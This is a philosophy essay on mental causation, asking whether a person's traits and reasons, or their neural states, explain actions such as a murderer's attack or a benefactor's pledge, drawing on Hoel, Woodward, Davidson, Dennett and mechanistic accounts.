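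Christian List and Peter Menzies argue for a stricter result in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009). They require a cause to pass two tests: if it were present, the effect would be present, and if it were absent, the effect would be absent. The man's trait passes both. N2 passes the first, but whether it passes the second depends on which state he would have been in without it. If that state would have been N1, N3 or N4, he would have attacked anyway, so N2 fails. List and Menzies would then say that the trait caused the attack and N2 did not. This reverses Kim's exclusion argument, because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one.

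But if he would otherwise have been in N6, N2 passes both tests and counts as a cause too. The description of the eight states doesn't settle which alternative is relevant. N3 is the natural choice if it differs from N2 by a few connections that change from day to day, but N6 might be if he is in N2 only because of a tumour. For a real person, then, whether the neural state counts as a cause would depend on how his brain varies and on what we compare him with.

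Sometimes the neural state makes the difference instead of the trait. Suppose the man attacks only in N2 and leaves the room in N1, N3 and N4. He has the trait in all four, since leaving is also a way to escape humiliation, but the trait is no longer enough for an attack, so N2 makes the difference. This version may be closer to the man his friends describe, who walked out of jobs and marriages before he killed anyone. His dread might explain why he did something to avoid exposure, while a more specific state explains why he killed this time.

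Those who favour neural explanations also have a good reply. "N1 or N2 or N3 or N4" is a neural description, and what it describes makes exactly the same difference as the trait. If neuroscientists found something the four states share, such as a level of activity across some population of cells, they could cite that as a proportionate cause. Proportionality requires leaving out details that don't matter, but it doesn't require psychological words. The trait has an advantage only if the four states have nothing in common that a neuroscientist would recognise, apart from what they lead the man to do.

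Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit drew a more cautious conclusion from cases like these. In one of their examples, water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks because a particular molecule strikes it hard enough to break a bond. The water's temperature made it almost certain that some molecule would do this. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs for" the cracking, and they call an explanation that cites it a program explanation. On this view, the murderer's dread ensures that he is in one of N1 to N4, but only the state he is actually in, N2, produces the attack. We learn from N2 how the attack came about, and from the dread that N1, N3 or N4 would also have led to it. Neither piece of information contains the other, so a neural explanation could not simply replace the explanation by trait.

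### Effective information

In *When the map is better than the territory*, Erik Hoel (2016) tries to show mathematically that a higher-level description can be the better causal model. He uses a measure called effective information. To calculate it, a researcher sets a system to each of its states, with some chosen frequency, and records which state it moves to next. Effective information is how much knowing the first state reduces her uncertainty about the next one, measured in bits.

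One of his examples has four states, and we can read it as a model of a trait. In states 1, 2 and 3, a man is disposed to avoid humiliation, and at each step he moves at random to one of those three states. In state 4 he lacks this disposition, and he stays there.

The researcher first describes the man neurally and puts him in each of the four states a quarter of the time. His next state is equally likely to be any of the four, an uncertainty of 2 bits. If she knows that he started in state 1, 2 or 3, three next states are still equally likely, which leaves log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty. If she knows that he started in state 4, no uncertainty remains. The average remaining uncertainty is ¾ × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

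We can instead describe him only by whether he has the trait. Each of the two states, present and absent, always leads to itself. If the researcher sets each state half the time, the effective information is 1 bit. The trait description has fewer states than the neural one but 0.19 bits more effective information, a gain that Hoel calls causal emergence.

The result depends on how often the researcher sets each state. Hoel defines an intervention on a higher-level state as an average over interventions on the lower-level states that make it up. Setting the trait to "present" half the time therefore means setting states 1, 2 and 3 a sixth of the time each, and state 4 half the time. With these weights, the uncertainty about the next neural state is about 1.79 bits. Knowing the starting state reduces this to ½ × 1.58 ≈ 0.79 bits, so the neural description also gives 1 bit. If the four neural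 states instead have equal weights, the trait is present three quarters of the time, and the trait description gives only 0.81 bits.

| Weights on states 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Neural description | Trait description |
|---|---|---|
| ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| ⅙, ⅙, ⅙, ½ | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The two descriptions get the same figure whenever they use the same weights. The trait description gains an advantage only when we compare its figure in the second row with the neural figure in the first.

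Hoel acknowledges that choosing a higher-level model "warps" the distribution of interventions, which he compares to sending messages over a noisy line. An engineer can get more information through by using only signals that the receiver can tell apart. A line's channel capacity is the most information it can carry under the best choice of signals, and Hoel's higher-level models can approach that limit but never exceed it. The capacity of the four-state system is 1 bit under either description. On this analogy, a trait is a good code for a noisy brain, which is a reason to use it, but the code doesn't increase the line's capacity.

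Larger versions of the model make the dependence on weights more obvious. With seven mingling states and one in which the man stays put, the neural figure is roughly half a bit. It approaches zero as the number of mingling states grows, because equal weights give the state without the trait an ever smaller share of the interventions. The trait description still gives 1 bit in each case. It would be odd if a man's neurons had less causal influence because a theorist had divided his neural states more finely.

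The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the gain disappears if one uses the frequencies with which the states actually occur. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) accepts this for the average but reports that some individual transitions still show a gain. It adds that a measure based on observed frequencies is not traditionally a measure of causation. Hoel defends equal weights by comparing them to a randomised trial. But effective information depends on the weights chosen, whereas a trial's estimate of a drug's average effect shouldn't depend on whether half or a third of the patients take it. Hoel also suggests that the weights could come from how often nature pushes a system into each state. The figure would then partly measure the man's surroundings.

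In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) notes that critics have attacked the equal weights, and he offers a new theory based on sufficiency and necessity. The sufficiency of a cause is the probability of the effect given the cause, and its necessity is 1 minus the probability of the effect when the cause is absent. To get a score, he averages each over the whole system, adds the two averages and subtracts 1. With equal weights, the neural description of the four-state man scores 0.33 and the trait description scores 1. With weights of ⅙, ⅙, ⅙ and ½, the neural score rises to 0.6, so the trait description still scores higher, but by less.

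The part of the argument that survives depends on changing the effect from the next state to the trait itself. State 1 is a poor guide to which state comes next, but it is sufficient for the trait to persist. It isn't necessary, because states 2 and 3 would also be sufficient. Yablo made the same point about scarlet and the pigeon. In the new theory, Hoel also retreats from the idea that one level wins out as the cause. He now credits each level with the causation it adds, so the neural level can keep some of it.

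According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), other researchers later made the standard for a good higher-level description stricter by also requiring the higher-level state to predict the lower-level one with a certain accuracy. Knowing that he has the trait leaves three neural states equally likely, so a trait would tend to do badly on this requirement whenever many neural states can realise it.

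### Hemlock, and a brother in reserve

If every cause has to be proportional to its effect, many familiar causal claims are false. On that requirement, hemlock didn't kill Socrates, because another poison would also have killed him, and the dog's bark didn't wake the baby if a slammed door would have woken her too. In *A Defense of Nonreductive Mental Causation*, Russo (2013) supports mental causes but concludes that few of our everyday causal judgements would be true if we applied the requirement consistently.

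List and Menzies's second test could also disqualify the trait. The eight-state example could be changed so that in N5 the man does not dread humiliation but is violently jealous, and attacks. If he would have been jealous had he not dreaded humiliation, he would have attacked anyway. His dread then fails the test, and the cause has to be something vaguer, such as a violent temper. A biographer who blamed the killing on humiliation would be making the same mistake as a neurologist who blamed it on N2.

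Cases with a back-up cause raise a further problem. Suppose the murderer's brother is waiting outside and will kill the acquaintance if the murderer loses his nerve. The death would then have happened without the murderer's dread, but he still caused it. Woodward can account for this by holding fixed the fact that the brother did nothing and asking what would have happened without the murderer. But the same method also supports counting N2 as a cause. If we hold fixed that the man is not in N1, N3 or N4 and then take away N2, he doesn't attack. Anyone who uses the method for the brother but not for the other neural states needs to explain why the two cases differ.

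Woodward himself doesn't make proportionality a condition of causation. He thinks the scarlet and the red can both cause the peck, and that proportionality helps us choose which to mention. This position seems better. Those who defend traits as causes need to show that the dread caused the attack, and their case holds even if N2 caused it too.

### Whether one can intervene on a trait

Michael Baumgartner argued that Woodward's theory, as it stood in 2003, rules traits out as causes. On that theory, an intervention on the murderer's dread must affect the attack only through the dread. But since mental states supervene on physical ones, nobody could remove the dread without changing his neural state, which also affects the attack independently of the dread. Any change to the dread therefore comes with a change to another cause of the attack, so it doesn't count as an intervention on the dread.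 Someone who could move a barometer's needle only by changing the air pressure would have a similar problem showing that the needle causes storms.

Woodward replied that the demand to hold other causes fixed makes sense only for things that can vary separately. Nobody can change a football team's total goals while holding each player's goals fixed, but this doesn't show that the total has no effect on the team's league position. He therefore amended his definition so that an intervention on a trait may also change whatever realises it. Baumgartner objected that no experiment could then distinguish a trait that has effects from one that only accompanies its realiser. Woodward's defenders can answer that, on their theory, causation is just the right kind of dependence, so the dread causes the attack if the attack depends on it in that way. This answer is consistent, but it won't persuade someone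 who thinks causation is more than dependence.

Weslake reaches a similar result by requiring that the variables in a causal model can be set independently to every combination of their values. Nobody could put the man in N2 and remove his dread, so his dread and his neural state cannot appear in the same model. But one model can relate the dread to the attack, and another can relate the neural state to it. Weslake counts something as a cause if at least one accurate model represents it as one, so both count and the exclusion principle is false. He denies that this makes causes depend on how we draw our diagrams, because a model is accurate only if what it implies about interventions is true.

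The man's attack would then have two causes, but they differ from those in the usual example of overdetermination, where two assassins kill the same victim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests for such cases by asking whether each cause would have brought about the effect without the other. Either assassin could have killed the victim alone, but the man cannot be in N2 without his dread.

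Writers on the subject have assumed that the physical properties underlying a mental state are enough for a person to be in that state, but Weslake says externalists reject this. He argues that interventionists can still answer the exclusion argument without the assumption, but that their answer exposes a limitation in their own theory.

### Is the better explanation a cause?

The hemlock example suggests that what best explains an event and what caused it are separate questions. A philosopher explaining why Socrates died might say that he drank poison, while a pathologist would want to know which one. The better explanation depends on who is asking, but what killed him stays the same. "He dreaded humiliation" is often a better explanation than "he was in N2", but that doesn't by itself show that the dread was a cause, and it certainly doesn't show that N2 was not.

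Much therefore depends on what causation is. According to Russo, many of Kim's arguments rest on the intuition that a cause must produce its effect, and that it isn't enough for the effect to depend on the cause. On that view, the murderer's neurons seem to produce his action, and his trait is at best what Jackson and Pettit say it is. Russo thinks there can be no mental causation if causes must produce their effects, and he defends an account based on dependence instead.

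The productive view has trouble with neurons too. A nerve signal reaching a muscle triggers the release of calcium inside the muscle fibres. The calcium shifts a protein that was blocking the fibres from pulling on each other, and the muscle contracts using energy it had already stored. As the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer pointed out, the nerve makes the muscle contract by removing an obstacle. If a cause has to pass something on to its effect, the murderer's motor neurons didn't cause his arm to move, which few physiologists would accept. They could be causes if the contraction only had to depend on the nerve signal, but then dependence should be enough for his dread as well. This doesn't prove that the dread was a cause, but it makes it hard to reject traits on the ground that only neurons produce anything.

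### Patterns that neurons treat alike

Some neuroscientists have begun to make a similar argument about the brain. In The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience*, Luiz Pessoa discusses a paper by the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell and his student Henry Potter. Researchers often look for "driving" causes. For example, they use light to switch on cells in a rodent's amygdala, and the animal freezes. Mitchell thinks this leaves out the conditions that determine what a signal will do, such as the strength of the connections between cells. The neuroscientist Peter Tse calls these conditions criterial causes. Pessoa also illustrates a related idea, that signals have effects because of what they mean to the animal. In his example, an animal learns to approach when it hears a tone because the tone predicts a reward. If the tone later comes to predict punishment, the animal learns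 to avoid it, although the signal from the auditory cortex is the same.

A trait looks more like a criterial cause than a driving one. The threat of exposure triggers the killing, and the man's dread is part of why such a threat leads him to violence when another man would laugh it off.

Mitchell also argues that the fine details of neural activity are often "arbitrary and incidental". Different patterns of firing can have the same effect on the cells that receive them, because those cells respond to only some of the differences between patterns, much as Sophie responds the same way to scarlet and crimson. Mitchell says that the patterns have their effects because of what they mean, and that a pattern's meaning just is the effects it has in the system.

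If that is what meaning is, a neuroscientist could accept all this without using any psychological words, since it is neurons that sort the patterns into groups. Mitchell gives good reasons to think that the best causal description of a brain often leaves out individual spikes. That doesn't show that "dread of humiliation" picks out one of the groups that matter.

The philosopher Aliya Rumana, who took part in the same discussion, doubts that the idea should change neuroscience very much. She points out that researchers usually learn what a neuron responds to by varying the task, not by altering the neuron. She thinks it can be misleading to call a neuron's standing properties causes in the same sense as its activity. She also thinks researchers have to find the driving causes first. For example, people can stop a movement they have already begun. Researchers first linked this ability to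 an area in the right frontal lobe, and only then proposed that signals from this area take a short route that lets them catch up with the original command to move. If Rumana is right, a search for whatever in the brain realises a trait would begin with the sort of experiment that Mitchell finds too narrow.

### Blame and the brain scan

The difference-making view has practical consequences in criminal law. To find someone guilty of a serious crime, a court usually has to establish a guilty mind as well as a harmful act. In *From Neuroscience to Law* (2020), Tuomas Pernu and Nadine Elzein interpret this to mean that the defendant's desires, intentions or decisions must have made a difference to the harm, so that it would not have happened if the defendant had been in a different mental state.

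Suppose the murderer's lawyer shows the jury a scan in which his amygdala responds strongly to insults, and says that his brain made him do it. Pernu and Elzein would say this confuses the neural realiser of a mental state with an external cause of it. Everyone already knew that the man needed a working brain to dread humiliation or act on that dread. The scan may show the brain activity that realises his dread, but it doesn't show that something other than his dread was responsible.

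A brain scan can matter if it supports other evidence that a defendant had lost control of his actions. Pernu and Elzein cite the schoolteacher whose tumour Burns and Swerdlow described. Doctors had independent reasons to think that his self-control had failed, and could then point to a physical cause. This method requires a comparison with people whose control is intact. Pernu and Elzein therefore argue that neuroscientists can help to excuse a particular defendant but cannot use the same method to show that nobody is ever in control, because there would be no one left for comparison.

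Their definition of a difference-maker requires only that the harm would not have happened without the mental state. The mental state doesn't have to exclude its neural realiser, so a court can hold the murderer responsible for acting from his dread and also accept a complete neural account of the killing. The definition still has the problem of the brother in reserve. If the brother would have killed the acquaintance anyway, the death didn't depend on the murderer's state of mind, yet no court would acquit him for that reason.

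## The case that reasons explain in a different way

If you asked the benefactor's wife why he pledged so much, she might say that he wanted to impress the other guests. From her answer we learn that he saw giving as a way to win admiration, and we can infer that he would probably have given little or nothing if no one had been watching. Neuroscientists with a full record of his brain could perhaps make the same prediction, but some philosophers think that no list of neural causes could show why the gift made sense to him.

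John McDowell distinguishes two ways of making something intelligible. One is to show that it is an instance of how things generally happen, as when a physiologist explains a muscle contraction by the release of calcium. The other is to show that a thought or action is roughly what it ought to be, given what else the person believes and wants. This second kind of explanation relies on relations of support, justification and conflict, which McDowell calls "the space of reasons", a phrase he takes from Wilfrid Sellars. These relations make criticism possible. If the other guests despise showy donors, the benefactor has chosen a bad way to win their admiration, and a friend could tell him so. The neurons that drive his hand follow the same chemistry whether he has judged well or badly.

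This account fits motives better than traits. The benefactor gives because the prospect of admiration attracts him, not because he reasons that he is vain and should therefore give. He might be ashamed to learn that he is vain. His vanity explains why the prospect of admiration matters so much to him. If McDowell is right, we understand the trait through the reasons it disposes him to act on.

### Having a reason and acting on it

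In 1963, Donald Davidson pointed out that a person can have one reason for an act but do it for another. The benefactor might want both to impress people and to help the hospital treat more patients, but give because of the first desire and not the second. Davidson asked what "because" could mean in such a case except that the first desire caused the act and the second did not.

At that time many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not be causes, according to *Reasons, actions, and the will*. One of their arguments was that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, whereas a desire to impress people by giving is connected in meaning with giving. Davidson replied that logical connections hold between descriptions of events, while causation holds between the events themselves, however we describe them. The phrase "the cause of the fire" is connected in meaning with "the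 fire", but the event it describes still caused the fire. Most philosophers of action came to agree with him that reasons explain actions causally.

Scott Sehon, among others, disagrees. In *Teleological Realism* (2005) he argues that the "because" refers to a goal, meaning that the benefactor gave *in order to* impress. We identify his goal by finding the interpretation that makes the most sense of his behaviour, both at the dinner and in other circumstances. A man who mainly wanted to help patients would have been just as willing to post a cheque, and might have asked how the hospital would spend it, while one who wanted admiration would have waited for the room to go quiet. Sehon thinks such explanations don't need a further fact about which desire caused the man's hand to move.

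Julia Tanney, whose essays appear in *Rules, Reason, and Self-Knowledge* (2013), holds that a reason explains an act by placing it in a context, much as learning the rules and the state of play helps someone understand a move in a game. If we can't tell which of two reasons the benefactor acted on, we need more of the context, such as what he said to his wife on the way home.

These accounts describe well how we find out why someone acted, but Davidson asked what makes the answer true. Alfred Mele used this question to challenge views like Sehon's, with a story about Martians who paralyse a man and then move his body just as he intends. The man wants to climb a ladder, and his body climbs it. His movements fit his goal, but he doesn't seem to be climbing, and the obvious reason is that his intention isn't what moves him. A non-causalist could answer that his body would not have stopped if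 he had changed his mind, so its movements weren't directed at his goal. That answer implies that directed movements would have been different if the person had wanted something else. On the interventionist theory of causation, this dependence is enough to make the wanting a cause. Sehon can still say that causation is more than dependence, but then his disagreement with Davidson is partly about the word "cause".

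Davidson's challenge may also prove less than he thought. Jennifer Hornsby (1999), in *Anomalousness in Action*, describes two women, Mary and Jane, who both deliberately leave a question unanswered. Both think the question is stupid and that stupid questions shouldn't get answers. Mary keeps silent for that reason, while Jane keeps silent because Jack is in the room and she never joins a discussion when he is there. Hornsby agrees with Davidson that the difference is causal, since Mary's opinion of the question affected what she did and Jane's did not. But Mary's not answering was not an event, so there was nothing for an inner event to cause. Hornsby concludes that we can causally explain why someone did something without finding an event in the mind that caused an event in the body.

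### Anomalous monism

Davidson did think that reasons and actions involve pairs of events, and he used this to argue that mental events are physical. He called his position anomalous monism. It is monism because mental events that interact with physical ones are themselves physical, and anomalous because no strict laws cover them as mental events. Davidson, in *Mental Events* (1970), starts from three premises, which we can apply to the benefactor:

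1. Some mental events cause physical events. His decision to pledge, for instance, caused his hand to move.
2. If one event causes another, the two fall under a strict law, one that has no exceptions.
3. There are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

The first two premises seem to require a strict law that connects decisions with hand movements, but the third rules it out. Davidson replies that an event falls under a law only when we describe it in a certain way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism*, a bomb destroys a bridge, and the explosion is the most newsworthy event of the day. The most newsworthy event of the day therefore caused the collapse, but describing the cause that way doesn't explain the collapse. Similarly, "his decision to pledge" refers to the cause of the hand movement, but a strict law would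 describe that cause differently. Davidson thinks only physics could supply such a law, so the decision must also have a physical description. In his view, that makes it a physical event.

Unlike David Lewis's argument, Davidson's doesn't depend on scientists finding the neural states that fill mental roles, and it doesn't identify which physical event the decision is. Davidson also thought that someone could know the entire physical history of the world and still be unable to predict or explain a single decision, described as a decision.

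The conclusion concerns events, and vanity is not an event. Davidson says that his theory does not cover states and attributes if these differ from events. It therefore applies to the benefactor's decision to give but not to his lasting disposition to show off. However, Davidson's reasons for the third premise also apply to traits, because one can't say what vanity is without mentioning what a vain person wants and believes.

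### Why there might be no strict laws about the mind

One of these reasons is that an attitude, such as a belief or desire, leads to behaviour only in combination with other attitudes. Davidson asks us to define, without using any mental words, what it is for a man to believe that there is life on Mars. Answering "Yes" when asked shows that he has the belief only if he understands English, means to answer, and takes the sounds as a question. Adding these conditions to the definition doesn't rid it of mental terms, because they are mental too and need further conditions of their own. Similarly, the desire to impress leads to a pledge only in someone who thinks that the guests admire donors, believes he can afford it, and isn't more worried about what his wife will say. Philosophers call this dependence among attitudes the holism of the mental.

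The other reason is that we have to treat people as largely rational to credit them with attitudes at all. People can be irrational, but most of their attitudes must fit together. Davidson compares this requirement to a principle of measuring length. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third. If our measurements seemed to show otherwise, we might suspect that the rods had bent or that our test was bad, but we could hardly give up the principle and go on talking about length. Likewise, suppose the benefactor says he wants everyone to admire his generosity and then pledges under a false name. We would look for an explanation that made sense of this, such as a plan to let the secret out later, or we would doubt that he had told us what he wanted.

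If a strict law guaranteed that everyone in neural state N wants to impress people, a brain scan could require us to attribute this desire to a man even if it made no sense given everything else he said and did. Davidson thinks we would then no longer be talking about desires, because we attribute desires according to how they fit a person's other attitudes, whereas we attribute neural states according to physical evidence.

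Davidson admits that his argument is not a proof. Measurements of length also depend on one another, but there are strict laws about length, so holism alone can't rule out strict laws about desire. McDowell tries to strengthen the argument by claiming that nobody can write down everything that rationality requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a psychophysical law would state how people *will* think, which could be predictable even if nobody could codify how they *ought* to think. William Child points out that generalisations about motives hold only for the most part and need a great deal of detail about the particular case. But the same is true of the generalisation that matches light when struck, and few people conclude from this that physics can't explain fire.

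Davidson allows that a physical description could apply to all and only the events of a given mental kind, though it might be a long and uninformative list. He denies only that the match would be a law, so his position doesn't depend on neural states and traits failing to match one to one. Someone who thinks that explanations that cite reasons are irreplaceable can therefore accept whatever neuroscientists discover about how much brains vary.

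Neuroscientists' generalisations also have exceptions, so a lack of strict laws can't be what separates psychology from neuroscience. For example, activity in the motor cortex moves the arm unless a nerve is damaged, a drug blocks the muscle or someone is holding the arm down. Davidson later said that a strict law would concern the distribution of forces and matter throughout a region much larger than the agent. If psychology differs in kind from neuroscience, the difference must come from rationality.

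### Kim's objection and Davidson's reply

Jaegwon Kim objected that anomalous monism leaves mental properties with no causal role. If events cause one another only when they fall under strict laws, and only physical properties appear in those laws, then the physical properties of the benefactor's decision determine what it causes. The fact that it was a decision to impress people seems irrelevant. In Fred Dretske's example of such an irrelevant property, a soprano shatters a glass by singing a word on a high note. The word has a meaning, but the meaning plays no part in shattering the glass.

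Davidson first replied, in 1993, that only events cause things, not their properties. On his view, the decision caused the hand to move, and it makes no sense to ask which of the decision's properties caused the movement. This is consistent with the rest of his theory, but it doesn't answer the soprano example. We can surely say that the pitch mattered and the meaning didn't, and Davidson needs some way to show that the desire to impress mattered as the pitch did.

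His first argument is that laws with exceptions are enough to make a property relevant to an explanation, and there are plenty of rough generalisations about what people do when they want to impress. His second appeals to supervenience. If the benefactor had not wanted to impress, something physical would have been different, and this could have changed what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this gets the order of dependence wrong, since the physical difference is supposed to account for the mental one. The appeal to rough laws seems stronger, because it gives the desire a role that the meaning of the soprano's word lacks. No generalisation, even a rough one, connects the meanings of words with broken glass.

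Kim also argued that a sufficient physical explanation leaves no room for an independent mental one. Davidson answered that the two explanations serve different interests. Suppose you ask a woman why she raised her hand, and she tells you that activity in her brain made her muscles contract. She has explained why her hand went up, but you wanted to know what she was doing and why. She might have been greeting a friend, for example. On this view, the movement and the action both need explaining, and only a reason makes the action intelligible.

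The division between reasons and physical causes isn't always neat. A decision to drink explains why a glass moves, and a blow to the head can explain why a thought occurs to someone. The schoolteacher's tumour helped to explain why he made sexual advances, although it gave him no reason to make them. Anyone who holds that only reasons can explain actions would have to deny this. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that neural causes can explain why a person had a desire, or why he failed to resist it, but don't show what he thought was worthwhile about acting on it.

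### Persons and their parts

In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), Daniel Dennett also distinguished two levels of explanation. If someone snatches her hand from a hot stove, we can say she did so because it hurt. This explanation is personal, because it concerns what she felt and did. There is no further account in the same terms of how the pain made her move. An explanation of how the movement came about has to be subpersonal: it has to describe nerves and other parts of her that don't themselves feel pain. Dennett thought philosophers got into difficulties when they mixed the two levels, for example by looking for the pain somewhere along the nerve.

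Hornsby defends this early distinction, and it fits her objection to Davidson. She would say that when we explain why the benefactor gave, we find a man who has reasons rather than reasons operating inside him. If we insist on an inner cause, it must be his wanting admiration together with his believing that a pledge would win it. But it is unclear whether these are two causes or one combined cause, and neither looks like something a law of physics could apply to. Hornsby keeps a form of monism in which persons are physical things with mental properties. This suits traits better than Davidson's version does, because vanity is a property of the man, so nobody needs to find an event inside him that is his vanity.

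McDowell and Hornsby reject Davidson's premise that every cause requires a strict law. McDowell contrasts the space of reasons with the realm of *law*, and he doesn't deny that reasons can be causes. They can therefore say that the benefactor gave because he wanted to impress, in a causal sense of "because", and still deny that neuroscientists could explain his gift by finding the right event in his brain. They still need to explain how such causes fit with physical ones, and Hornsby's remark that persons are "causally complex physical beings" explains little of this.

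### Dennett's real patterns

Dennett's later work focuses on prediction. He distinguishes three "stances" we can take to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance we use the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up. From the design stance we assume that it will work as designed. From the intentional stance we ask what it would be rational for the thing to do, given the beliefs and goals it ought to have. In *Intentional Systems* (1971) he applies these to a chess-playing computer. Predicting its next move from its physics would work in principle but take an absurd amount of labour, so a player asks what the best move is. Dennett adds that we generally keep the physical stance for breakdowns, as when the machine isn't plugged in. People treat one another in much the same way, and hardly anyone asked about the schoolteacher's orbitofrontal cortex until his conduct stopped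 making sense.

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives a test for when a pattern is real, which can help judge whether beliefs and traits are more than useful fictions. Dennett's example is a picture made of 900 black and white dots. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of black and white bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. According to Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the complete list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. "He gives when people will see him do it" could pass this test because it condenses decades of the benefactor's donations into one sentence, even if he once gave anonymously after his mother died.

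Dennett's other example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. Anyone with enough patience can use the rule and the present state of the grid to predict every later state without error. Mathematicians have shown that a pattern of cells could work as a computer, so a large enough pattern could play chess. Someone who saw that it was playing chess could predict its future by thinking about good moves, instead of calculating the state of trillions of cells. She would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray cells might damage it, but she would have far less to calculate.

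Paul Churchland expects neuroscientists to find a better pattern than everyday psychology. Dennett accepts that a detailed neural description would predict some of what we now dismiss as noise, but he doubts that the improvement would justify the extra calculation. That gives us a practical reason to keep explaining actions by traits, but it doesn't settle whether a being with unlimited time and memory would miss anything without such explanations. If a pattern in the Game of Life were playing chess, she could predict every cell, but she couldn't say that it had just made a blunder unless she also knew it was playing chess. McDowell would regard this as a loss of understanding, though a reader interested only in prediction might not.

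Dennett also thinks that these patterns have causal powers. A restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch" would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what it means to passers-by would affect the crowd more than changing the colour of its letters. He thinks this sort of test is enough to establish causation, without a strict law. This brings him close to those who defend traits as difference-makers and separates him from Davidson, Sehon and Tanney. Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, objects that Dennett's notion of a pattern is too weak to support realism about the mind, and that he avoids explaining how the intentional level relates to more physical ones. A pattern in someone's conduct may well be real in Dennett's sense, but we can still ask what in the person produces it.

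### Bennett and Hacker on what brains do

Neuroscientists often say that parts of the brain decide, interpret or remember. The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argue in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003) that this is a conceptual mistake. They call it the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. An aeroplane needs its engines in order to fly, but the engines don't fly. Similarly, a murderer needs his amygdala in order to feel threatened, but his amygdala doesn't feel threatened. We attribute wants and decisions to people because of what they say and do, and a brain doesn't say or do anything of that kind. Bennett and Hacker therefore think "his brain decided to strike" makes no sense, so no experiment could show it to be true or false.

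Dennett replied that he had warned in 1969 against confusing persons with their parts, and he agreed that it would be wrong to credit a part of the brain with a full-blown belief. But he thought scientists could credit it with something weaker, just as a small child "sort of" believes that her father is a doctor before she understands what doctors are. Parts of the brain do things that resemble guessing and deciding, and describing them this way lets scientists divide a clever system into stupider ones, until they reach parts so simple that a machine could do their work. Dennett thought the value of this approach depends on whether it leads to good explanations, and that studying how people ordinarily use the word "decide" can't settle that.

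Dennett has the stronger argument about scientific practice. Scientists often extend the meanings of ordinary words, and a neuroscientist who says that a cell "votes" for a direction of movement can state exactly what she means. But Bennett and Hacker's objection still matters to anyone who wants to replace explanations that cite traits with neural ones. If a neuroscientist explains the killing by saying that the murderer's amygdala judged the remark humiliating, she has moved the psychological description from the man to a part of him. To replace that description, she would have to say what the amygdala did without using words like "judged" and "humiliating", and still explain why this remark mattered to him when a louder or ruder one might not have.

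## The case for explaining traits by mechanisms at several levels

Carl Craver, William Bechtel and Gualtiero Piccinini think neuroscientists explain psychological capacities much as Dennett recommended, by dividing an intelligent system into less intelligent parts, but they require those parts to be real parts of the brain. To explain the murderer's capacity to take offence, they would identify parts of his brain that each do something simpler than judging a remark humiliating, and show how the arrangement of those parts gives him that capacity. He would still take offence after they had explained this, just as hearts still pump after physiologists have explained how.

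### Mechanisms and their levels

A mechanism is a set of parts whose activities, organised in space and time, together produce some phenomenon. The organisation matters because swapping parts can stop the mechanism from working, as it does with the wheels in a clock. Swapping the grains in a heap of sand, by contrast, doesn't change the heap's weight.

A history of the murderer's schooldays might explain how he came to dread humiliation. Another question is how the dread works now, meaning which parts of him do what when someone threatens to expose him. Mechanists count answers to both questions as causal explanations, but only the second involves levels.

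In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver describes a mouse finding its way around a maze. Its hippocampus forms something like a map, cells there strengthen their connections as the map forms, and receptor molecules on those cells let in calcium. Each item is a working part of the one before, which puts it at a lower level. These levels are local to a mechanism, so a receptor is at a lower level than its own cell but neither higher nor lower than a valve in the mouse's heart. There is therefore no single neural level across the whole brain, and the person needn't be the top level either. The murderer could be one part of a larger mechanism, such as a circle of friends in which gossip spreads.

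In *Reducing psychology while maintaining its autonomy via mechanistic explanations* (2007), Bechtel accepts that mechanistic explanations are reductionist in that they appeal to parts and what the parts do. But he distinguishes them from theory reduction, in which scientists derive the laws of one science from those of another. He has also argued that researchers need to study how a mechanism's parts are organized and the environment it operates in, as well as the parts themselves. Someone who studied only the murderer's amygdala would not learn that an acquaintance was about to expose him.

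Craver and Bechtel also deny that a whole and its parts act on each other. On their view, the threat of exposure causes the man's fear, and the firing in his amygdala is part of that fear rather than an effect of it. The fear and the firing are therefore not rival causes of the blow, contrary to Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument.

### Craver's test for a working part

Most parts of the murderer's body have nothing to do with his dread. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, a post on the Brains blog, describes a test Craver proposed for identifying those that do. The item must be a part of the whole, and the two must be mutually manipulable, meaning that changing what either one does changes how the other behaves.

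Experiments on spatial memory can start with the brain or with behavior. Richard Morris and colleagues (1986) gave rats a drug that blocks one type of receptor, and the rats had trouble learning the location of a platform hidden in a pool. Other researchers let rats explore an enclosure and found hippocampal cells that fire only when the animal is in a particular place.

Neither kind of experiment is enough alone. A scan might show activity in a region that contributes nothing to the man's reaction, and a drug might stop the reaction just by making him drowsy. Even both together can mislead. Insults make his heart race, and stopping his heart would prevent an outburst, but his heart isn't part of what makes him touchy. Craver answers that stopping the heart disrupts nearly everything a person does, whereas changing a real component has more specific effects. This seems right, though researchers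 then have to judge how specific the effects must be.

The second half of the test is harder to apply to traits. Insulting the man sets off his disposition but doesn't change it, so a researcher who recorded his brain during an insult would learn which parts are active when he takes offence. To find out which parts make him prone to take offence, she would have to change the trait itself, perhaps through years of therapy, and compare his brain before and after.

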